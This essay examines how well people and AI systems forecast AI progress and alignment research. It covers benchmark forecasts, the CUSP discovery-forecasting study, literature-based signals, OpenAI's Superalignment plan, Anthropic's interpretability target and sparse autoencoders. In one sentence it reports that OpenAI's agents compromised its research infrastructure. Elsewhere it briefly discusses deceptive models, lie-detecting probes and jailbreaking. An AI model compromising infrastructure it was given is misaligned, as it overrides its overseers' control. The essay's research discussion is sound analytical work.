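| RE-Bench | machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

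These forecasts were much better than those in Steinhardt's first year. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the benchmarks, about 80% of the ranges contained it, as good calibration requires. But five related scores from one year are a small sample, even with many forecasters.

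The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly due to luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall median.

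Some respondents expected AI companies to withhold high Cybench scores, because a good hacking score might worry regulators, but the companies published them. The OSWorld forecasts are harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters were predicting scores on a somewhat different test.

Forecasters did worse at predicting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained it.

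### Who was too slow in 2026

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

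In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, the panel that also gave forecasts about the Millennium problems. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI systems reached 94% by September. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but the record was already 53% at the end of 2025.

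Todd did better on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar forecast that its author made in mid-January, for tasks that AI completes half the time. By early March, that forecast was clearly too conservative.

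Forecasts can vary a lot in quality even on a single benchmark, as they did on FrontierMath. In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest's respondents predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd had at least seven more months of evidence and predicted a lower score for a date a year later. He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether this would last. He therefore often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

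That explanation also makes the many misses weaker evidence about forecasters. If one unexpected acceleration raised scores in mathematics, programming and everything else, ten forecasts that were too low are closer to one mistake than to ten separate ones.

Some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI companies automating their own research and building superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace their scenario described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Adding a year of progress to every forecast to correct for the average error would have made this one worse.

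### Why a score is easier to forecast than a breakthrough

A benchmark has a current score and usually some earlier ones, so a forecaster can extend the trend on a suitable scale. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. That rule can't hold for high scores, because a score of 60% can't double. A common solution is to use the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of problems solved. A score of 50% gives odds of 1, and 90% gives odds of 9.

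The odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath rose from about 0.02 when the survey opened to 0.69 at the end of 2025, a 34-fold increase in 13 months. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have been about 89% in September 2026, near the actual 94%. If the score had instead kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would have reached only 67%.

This makes forecasting look easier than it was. Someone who started the trend from o3's 24% would have found that the odds grew only 2.2-fold in 2025 and predicted about 55% for September 2026. Both starting points were defensible in December 2025.

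A benchmark score also reflects the combined effect of many improvements, so a forecaster doesn't have to know which ones will happen. Before his 2023 forecast for MATH, Steinhardt listed several possible sources of progress, including larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and thought they could easily add 14 percentage points in total. The actual gain was about 19. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too, and he hadn't considered that a new record-holder might do less training specifically on mathematics than Minerva did, which is what happened. His forecast still turned out well, because some of these mistakes offset others and any kind of improvement counted towards the score.

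A forecast of a breakthrough doesn't have this safety margin. If a reliable deception test depends on one missing idea, progress on everything else won't make the test possible.

Breakthroughs also occur on benchmarks, and forecasters predict scores badly around them. Minerva and o3 each raised a record by more than 20 points at once. Most forecasts made just before such a jump are too low, and the FrontierMath forecasts made just after o3 were a little too high.

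### Capability and robustness

Robustness has continued to improve slowly since Steinhardt's contest. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the CIFAR-10 record reached 70.69% in 2023, so the level that forecasters expected by June 2022 arrived roughly a year late. The paper's best model scored about 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a record of 75.28% in July 2026. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose from 2 to 3 in four years, compared with a more than 700-fold rise on FrontierMath in less than two years.

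Part of the reason is that robustness is a harder kind of target. The usual way to make a classifier robust is to attack it during training, which means looking for

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the pixels. The function f is the network, θ is its adjustable settings, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over all photographs. The attacker picks the δ that makes the penalty as large as possible, and the developer picks the θ that makes this worst case as small as possible. Ordinary training leaves out the attacker and only reduces the average penalty.

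Training against an attacker takes more computation because the computer has to search repeatedly for a damaging δ. With the usual ten-step search, each round takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. The resulting model is also less accurate on normal inputs. Bunzel found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. A company may therefore have to accept lower accuracy to gain robustness, whereas it can sell improvements in mathematical ability.

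Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy, about what people score, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The trend therefore mostly shows what won't work. It implies that researchers need a better training method or a better attack test, but it doesn't indicate when they will have either.

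One image benchmark is a narrow basis for a claim about safety in general. Many researchers have also moved on to studying attacks on language models, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel analysed are from 2024, so the recent standstill may partly reflect a lack of effort. Still, the benchmark provides a clear example of a safety-related score that didn't rise along with capability.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. Forecasters can easily predict these scores by extending the capability trend, but a higher score may only mean that the model is more capable. To know whether alignment is catching up, they need a measure that doesn't improve automatically with every new model, and the capability trend is little help in forecasting such a measure.

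None of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest's survey measured safety in this sense. The closest questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high during 2025, and it did. They gave 60% for an increase in the cybersecurity rating and 65% for model autonomy, and both went up. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April, so a fourth question, about that rating, had no answer. These are forecasts of how much harm a model could help cause, so even a perfect record on them wouldn't show that anyone can predict when researchers will learn to prevent that harm.

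## AI systems and publication records used to forecast discoveries

A language model is trained on far more of the scientific literature than any person has read, so it might predict discoveries better. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into 17,429 questions, in a collection called CUSP. Most of the results came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest from widely read AI papers and benchmark leaderboards.

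CUSP has four kinds of question. The researchers put all four to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with training data up to August 2025, about a paper from December 2025. The paper reported that drugs favouring a particular step in how the opioid receptor works can strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. Asked whether anyone would show this by December 2025, the model answered no, because such a specific finding had a low base rate. It picked the wrong option from four kinds of drug design, and predicted November 2029 as the date of the finding. It also had to propose a method of its own, which another AI model graded out of 10.

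The table gives the results for all six models, counting only discoveries published after each model's training data ended.

| Model | Training data end | Mechanism, from four options | Whether it would happen | Own proposal, out of 10 | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 5.0 | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 4.0 | 12.6 months late |
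| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 4.2 | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 3.3 | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 46.6% | 52.6% | 3.9 | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 3.5 | 4.9 months late |

Two misleading scores make GPT-5.4 seem good at forecasting the content of a discovery and no better than chance at forecasting whether it will happen. Rescher would have expected the content to be harder to forecast.

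The multiple-choice question is easier than real forecasting because it gives the result and lists four methods, one of which is implied to achieve it. A real forecaster has no such list. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own method, it averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the published one, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4o, a much older model. The score for technical detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, so the newer model's plans are much more detailed but only slightly closer to what scientists went on to do. A plan can be good without matching the paper, since most problems have more than one solution.

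The yes/no questions, by contrast, are too fine-grained. To create false claims, the researchers had a language model alter true ones, usually by raising a number or adding a condition. One true claim was that a film one micrometre thick would reduce electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels. In the false version, the figure was 75. Someone could correctly foresee a big advance in thin shielding without knowing which figure was correct. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 63.5% of the true claims and 60.3% of the altered ones.

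GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on discoveries from before August 2025, which required no forecasting. On a sample of 500 events, unrestricted web search raised its score only to 60%, although the papers were online. The 49% score is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-5.4 can judge that researchers in a field are about to solve a problem.

People did better than GPT-4o on some of these questions. Wu and colleagues gave both the same background material for 100 AI results. The participants got 73% of the yes/no questions right, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% of the mechanism questions, against 40%. This suggests that the results were at least partly predictable. But the participants answered after many of the events had happened, and although the researchers told them to skip any result they recognised, they may have remembered more than they realised. Nobody compared the participants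 with GPT-5.4.

### Why the predicted dates look late

Wu and colleagues conclude that AI models systematically predict discoveries too late, and warn that this could delay investment in fast-moving fields. The data can't support that conclusion, because every dated event in CUSP had happened by March 2026. The collection therefore excludes results still awaited in April 2026, including any that models would have predicted too early.

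Suppose, with invented numbers, that in August 2025 a forecaster considers 100 possible results, each with a hazard rate of 0.2 per year. The forecaster knows this rate exactly and gives the date by which each result has a 50% chance of arriving, which is ln 2 / 0.2 ≈ 3.5 years away. By the end of March 2026, about 11 have arrived, on average between three and four months after the forecast. If only those 11 enter the data, the forecasts look more than three years too late, even though the forecaster made no mistake. Including the other 89 would correct this impression.

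This happens with any distribution of dates. If T is the time until a result arrives and c is the time at which data collection stops, then

E[T | T ≤ c] < E[T]

whenever T has some chance of being greater than c. An honest forecaster has to allow for late arrivals, and the selection removes them. GPT-5.4 may really be too slow, but an average error of 9.5 months doesn't show it.

The answers were also more scattered than the average suggests. About 46% of GPT-5.4's dates were more than two years off. It must have dated some discoveries too early, because otherwise these errors alone would have made the average error at least 0.456 × 24 ≈ 11 months.

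The selection also affects a comparison that makes the models look especially bad. CUSP scores each date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a perfect answer scores 1. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.27, while a baseline that always gave the mean date of the test events would have scored 0.857. But those events all fell in the seven months from September 2025 to March 2026. Anyone who knew this could answer December every time, never be more than three months out, and score about 0.85 if the events were spread evenly. The baseline does well because it uses the collection period, which no forecaster could have known. Llama 3.3, the worst model at mechanisms, had the best date score of the six, probably because so many of its answers fell around the middle of 2025.

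To test forecasts fairly, testers have to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and keep those about results that never arrive. They should ask for the probability that a result arrives by each of several dates. The forecaster in the example would have given each of the 100 results an 11% chance by March 2026, and the arrival of 11 would have counted in their favour. Testers also have to wait until the whole forecast period has passed. *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (2026) scores forecasts about research topics only then, because cutting periods short had exaggerated the model's advantage at long range.

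CUSP also includes some questions about the future, which Wu and colleagues call a time capsule. In April 2026, when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, they asked six models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six had predicted. Because the researchers asked this question before the answer was known, it is better evidence that the models forecast progress too late. But the first questions to be settled are always those where the event came early, so results on the remaining questions may differ.

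### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

There don't seem to be any published CUSP scores for models newer than GPT-5.4. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a narrower task. They described a set of laboratory experiments and asked an AI agent to rank them by result. In one case, 13 versions of a chemical reaction differed only in one additive, and the agent had to rank them by how much product they gave. It had up to eight hours and could search the web and run simulations, but it wasn't allowed to look up the original study.

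The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on the reaction task. Over 100 tasks built from recent papers, the average ranged from 0.227 for the weakest set-up to 0.478 for the best. Another 16 tasks used unpublished experiments, which no model could have seen in training, and 12 of the 13 set-ups beat chance on them. So current models have some ability to predict experimental results. The averages don't show how well the models would do on experiments in general, because the researchers left out easy orderings and selected most of the published tasks partly for difficulty. They judged difficulty mainly by how GPT-6 Astra did in trial runs.

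At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra typically took almost five times as long as at medium, with no measurable gain. The rankings from different set-ups correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so agreement among several models that an experiment will work is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

Scale Labs runs a similar test of predicting experimental results, on which Gemini 3 Pro led other models from 2025 with a score of about 25%. As in CUSP, models did better when choosing from a list of answers than when producing their own.

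*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to AI research. Each question gives a research goal, a set of benchmarks and two ideas, and the model predicts which idea will score higher. For instance, the ideas might be two jailbreaking methods, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safety training, and the one that succeeds more often scores higher. Both ideas have already been tested, so there is an objective answer. Leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. The researchers thought that models needed better preparation for the task, and built their own system, which they also tested on unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models for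 the same task, with pairs of ideas taken from public leaderboards.

A team could use a system that did this well to choose which of two lie-detecting probes to try first, and so raise the hazard rate for finding one that works. The system wouldn't predict when a probe will be good enough, since the better of two ideas can still be useless. Both projects also rely on benchmark scores, and strategic deception still lacks a trustworthy benchmark.

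### Signals in the research literature

Other forecasters look for patterns in what scientists publish. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the machine-learning papers published on a topic up to some date and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. Another model then looked for matches among papers from the following three to four months. GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 49% of attempts when given a set of abstracts and in 76% when given a short summary of recent work instead. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 57% to 95%.

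The small model probably didn't outscore GPT-4.1 by better understanding the future of machine learning. Its ideas were broader, and each attempt could match any of more than 300 later papers on average. The researchers couldn't tell how much of its lead came from this. Rescher's trade-off between detail and security applies here too, so a high success rate is hard to interpret unless someone also measures how specific the forecasts were.

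Forecasts from concept networks avoid vague wording because they are about named pairs of concepts. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, linked two concepts in quantum computing if enough papers in a year dealt with both. They trained a program to predict which pairs would be linked one to five years later, using features such as how many other concepts were linked to both. Its AUC was about 0.95, which means it had about a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen pair that became linked above one that didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

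In the main test, the researchers split most of their data at random, so the program could learn from later years than the ones it was tested on. But when they trained it only on earlier years and tested it on links in 2022 and 2023, it did just as well in robotics, advanced materials and brain implants. The link predictions therefore seem solid. Despite the title, Maillart and colleagues say they forecast only the combinations of ideas that may come before breakthroughs, not the breakthroughs themselves. They haven't yet tested how often such a link leads to anything important, and most new combinations presumably don't.

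Signals are also much easier to find after a discovery than before it. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, illustrates this with sofosbuvir, a drug that cures hepatitis C. Gracia's program for detecting new topics, run on old medical papers, dates the drug's rise to July 2011, when it had only a code name and appeared in eight papers. American regulators approved it 29 months later. Other reasonable ways of dating the rise put it as little as seven months before approval. Gracia picked the case because it was famous and says it proves nothing.

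The same caution applies to a more impressive result that Gracia describes. The Office of Portfolio Analysis at the US National Institutes of Health examined co-citations, which link two papers when a later paper cites both. It looked for a characteristic pattern in these links before 21 breakthroughs linked to major prizes between 1984 and 2014. Using only the data available in each year, it found the pattern on average more than five years before the papers that announced the discoveries.

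Five years' warning would be very useful for planning, but the 21 cases were chosen because they had succeeded, so they don't show how often the pattern appears without a breakthrough following. A forecaster needs to know that too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 topics lead to a breakthrough, and that the pattern appears in nine of those 10 but also in 2% of the others. It would then flag about 209 topics, of which nine, or 4%, lead to a breakthrough. That is more than 40 times the base rate, so the pattern could help a funder decide where to look, but a laboratory that planned around any one of these signals would usually not see the breakthrough it had planned for.

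### Bets sealed in advance

Gracia's main contribution is a set of rules for testing such claims. Before the outcome can be known, the forecaster has to fix the date, the pool of candidate topics, the rule for judging them and the comparison with chance. Each list names exactly 20 topics. If n(y) is the number of papers on a topic in year y, a topic listed in June of year Y succeeds if

n(Y+3) ≥ 3 × n(Y−1) and n(Y+3) ≥ 100

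It fails if n(Y+3) is at most 70% of n(Y−1). Anything in between counts as neither.

Gracia first applied this to lists for 2017 to 2022, which had 120 places in total. The program filled 85 of them with successes and three with failures. Topics picked at random from the whole medical literature would have given 1.8 successes, so the program did 47 times better than that. It first narrows the field to a pool of promising candidates, and a random draw from that pool would have given 26.7 successes. Its ranking of the candidates was therefore about three times better than chance.

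Gracia developed the program knowing how these topics had turned out, so even that result isn't a forecast. To see how much luck could explain, Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best result from all the methods tried during development. None exceeded 47 successes, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the 85, but hindsight can influence a design in ways that shuffling doesn't capture. Gracia, who works for a company called Loxyn, keeps the program's design secret, so outsiders can judge it only by its results.

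The real test will come when Gracia's six lists fall due, five in early 2029 and one in early 2030. Gracia has recorded a digital fingerprint of each list in the Bitcoin blockchain, so any later change would be detectable. If the lists do no better than chance, Gracia promises to report publicly that the earlier success was an artefact.

Gracia found only one earlier case in which forecasters fixed their criteria and then tested them on later years. In that case, Khanbayov and Kurban set their criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. Of the topics they flagged, 27% turned out as forecast, twice the base rate of 13.5%. That improvement is useful, but there were still nearly three false alarms for every success.

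These bets also succeed if scientists merely write more about a topic. The number of papers on lie detection for AI models could triple in three years because the problem had become urgent, or because several detectors had failed and researchers were writing about why.

### Sudden advances in electronics

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured product performance instead of papers. They used 1.74 million records of electronic components to track the best products on the market, and counted an advance whenever the performance of the top 1% improved by more than about 26%. In the 29 capabilities they studied closely, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the gain over the three years starting with an advance came in the first year. Benchmark records jumped in the same way when Minerva and o3 came out, and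 a smooth trend line through such data poorly predicts any particular year.

They then tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities, training their models only on years before the one they were predicting. A simple model used four facts about a capability's history, such as its recent improvement and the time since its last advance. A second model added 20 facts about the market, including competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years and lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average. It also made the model overconfident. When the second model gave a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one happened only 10% of the time.

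Neither model was much use for estimating probabilities. Advances happened in about 11% of the cases tested, so always forecasting 11% would have given a Brier score of 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.098. The simple model also scored 0.098, and the one with 20 more indicators did worse, at 0.105. The constant forecast has a small advantage because it uses a rate that nobody knew exactly beforehand. Still, anyone who adjusts a base rate for an alignment result using trends in papers, funding and staff should first check on past cases that the adjustments help.

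## Two dated targets: OpenAI's four-year plan and Anthropic's interpretability goal

Some AI companies have set dates for alignment breakthroughs. These dates are mostly targets, to which the companies commit people and money, rather than forecasts, which give the probability that a result will arrive on time. A manager who thinks a project has an even chance of finishing within two years may still set a one-year deadline, because a tight deadline makes people work faster. The estimate and the deadline can both be sensible, but anyone who mistakes the deadline for a forecast will expect the result too early.

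Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as a "forcing function" to get departments to work together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company decided in May 2026 not to set a new dated goal for data retention, partly because other internal processes would provide enough pressure. On the same day it postponed a security deadline by four and a half months to free resources for another goal. Neither decision is evidence of how hard the work was.

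### Four years to align superintelligence

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, led the team.

OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute (processing power) it had secured by that date for the work, spread over the four years. The amount was based on what the company had in 2023, so if its compute hypothetically grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total.

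As AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains, the team planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use that system to solve the rest of the problem. Training such a system requires feedback on work that people struggle to judge, so other AI systems would help them judge it. The team would also train a model on tasks that people can check, then study how it behaves on tasks that nobody can. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught the worst cases.

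This plan avoids Popper's short argument because OpenAI gave a date for the solution without describing it. The plan depended on two uncertain steps: OpenAI had to build the automated researcher, which was then supposed to find the solution. OpenAI gave no probability for either step, but it called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success wasn't guaranteed.

OpenAI specified in a footnote that solving the problem included providing evidence and arguments that would convince "the machine learning and safety community". This is a stricter test than the Metaculus question about an OpenAI announcement, since the company couldn't pass it just by announcing success. But OpenAI didn't say who belonged to this community or how many of them it had to convince. Specialists who looked at the same models in 2025 and 2026 disagreed about whether alignment was already solved, so the community might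 well have been divided in July 2027.

The team lasted a little over ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20%.

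The research continued in several places. Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same line of research, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, another OpenAI founder, took over OpenAI's alignment work, then left for Anthropic that August. The team's best-known question, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, has since become a test problem for AI agents that do alignment research.

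July 2027 is still seven months away, so the target hasn't formally failed. Missing it would be poor evidence about whether people can forecast alignment research, because OpenAI set the date for a team with certain leaders and a certain amount of compute, and the team soon had neither. It is fairest to treat the Superalignment team as Bergal treated open conjectures, dropping it from the analysis after ten months as neither a success nor a failure.

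A forecaster in 2023 also had to estimate how likely OpenAI was to keep its promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fully funded team had a 30% chance of success by July 2027, an unfunded one had a 5% chance, and OpenAI had a 50% chance of funding the team throughout. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5%, or 17.5%. Knowing a lot about neural networks helps in estimating the first two figures, but the third depends on company politics.

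### An automated research intern

OpenAI later set dates for the research system itself. In *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, Bellan (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had used its own metrics to judge that it had met the goal.

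The company reported that in mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although they had more compute too.

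Most of these figures measure how much people use the agents. Evidence about whether the agents succeed is more relevant to the definition, but more mixed. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern also needs help, so this is consistent with the announcement, but a stricter judge could have decided that the agents didn't meet the definition. OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result.

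If we accept OpenAI's verdict, the date was very accurate. But this was a capability target, and the company could extend an existing trend, as forecasters do with benchmark scores. Better models, better tools and more compute all helped, and nobody had to find one missing idea.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, due by March 2028. OpenAI says that such a system could also do alignment research. The 2023 plan needed a similar system well before its July 2027 deadline, to leave time for the system to solve the rest of the problem. The current target is eight months after that deadline. The two systems may not be identical, but this gap is a better sign of how the four-year plan is going than the fact that the team was disbanded.

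OpenAI gives no new date for aligning superintelligence. It now says that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities, and that it will slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough. In the summer of 2026 it paused some training for two weeks after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. To keep its promise, OpenAI may have to miss its own date for an automated researcher, even if it knows how to build one.

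### Amodei's goal and his forecast

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared the tool he wanted to a medical scan. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, change its training, and scan it again to see whether the change had worked. He wanted this soon because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist in 2026 or 2027.

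Amodei's forecast was less optimistic than Anthropic's 2027 target. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The target may be slightly easier to meet, since it covers only "most" problems and doesn't mention very advanced AI. But the dates probably differ mainly because Anthropic based its target on what it needed rather than on what Amodei expected.

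We can roughly estimate what the forecast implies for the target. Suppose that "bet strongly" means an 80% chance by April 2035, and that the hazard rate is constant. Then

1 − e^(−10h) = 0.8, so h ≈ 0.16 per year

This gives a 35% chance by the end of 2027, or 24% by the beginning. Amodei's own range starts in 2030, so his estimate for 2027 may have been lower. A target can be good even with a one-in-three chance of being met, but someone who planned to rely on the scan in 2027 would have misread the essay.

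### The bet on sparse autoencoders

Amodei's optimism rested partly on a method for separating the concepts in a network. A neuron in a neural network is a unit that combines numbers from earlier units and passes on a new number, its activation. In early image models, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels or to whole cars. In language models, Anthropic's researchers found a few similarly specific neurons, but most seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas.

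They explained this by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. This can work if few concepts appear at once. For example, if two neurons are the axes of a graph, three concepts can be arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, measuring along its arrow gives 1. Measuring along either of the others gives −½, which the network can treat as zero. So two neurons can store three concepts, but neither neuron has a clear meaning of its own. If all three concepts appear at once, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost.

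A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, and then to rebuild the original activations from them. In a simple version,

f = ReLU(Wx + b)
x̂ = Vf + c
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is its reconstruction, and f is the longer list of new units, called features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers choose λ to balance the two.

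Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published this approach for language models in mid-September 2023, and Anthropic's researchers published it within three weeks, in early October. Both groups had started from the same published ideas about superposition.

The features looked much easier to understand than the neurons. Amodei mentions one for music that expresses discontent and another for hedging or hesitation. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. When it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of what researchers needed to find.

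A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, but it doesn't directly reward features that help catch a dangerous model. In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using these features to detect harmful requests, including kinds that the training examples didn't cover. Probes that used the model's raw activations did better than probes that used sparse autoencoder features, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

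In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues announced a wider change. Their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with experiments to measure whether a method helps. A leading team no longer thought full reverse-engineering was the best use of its time, though this didn't show that it was impossible.

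### Neurons that may have been readable all along

Other researchers began to doubt that separating the neurons had been necessary. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the contest on benchmark scores, was a co-author.

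In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its main evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found that an image model called InceptionV1 seemed to spread its information about cars over neurons for dogs. They thought the information was stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that nobody seems to have published a second example of the right kind.

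Another famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with changes that engineers had since invented to help deep networks learn. The size of the model and the training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, those neurons should have responded to unrelated things instead.

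Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from newer models and better tools, but part depends on what counts as one job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He counts this as one job that grew, though a stricter judge might count separate jobs. He admits that the percentage changes with such choices, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

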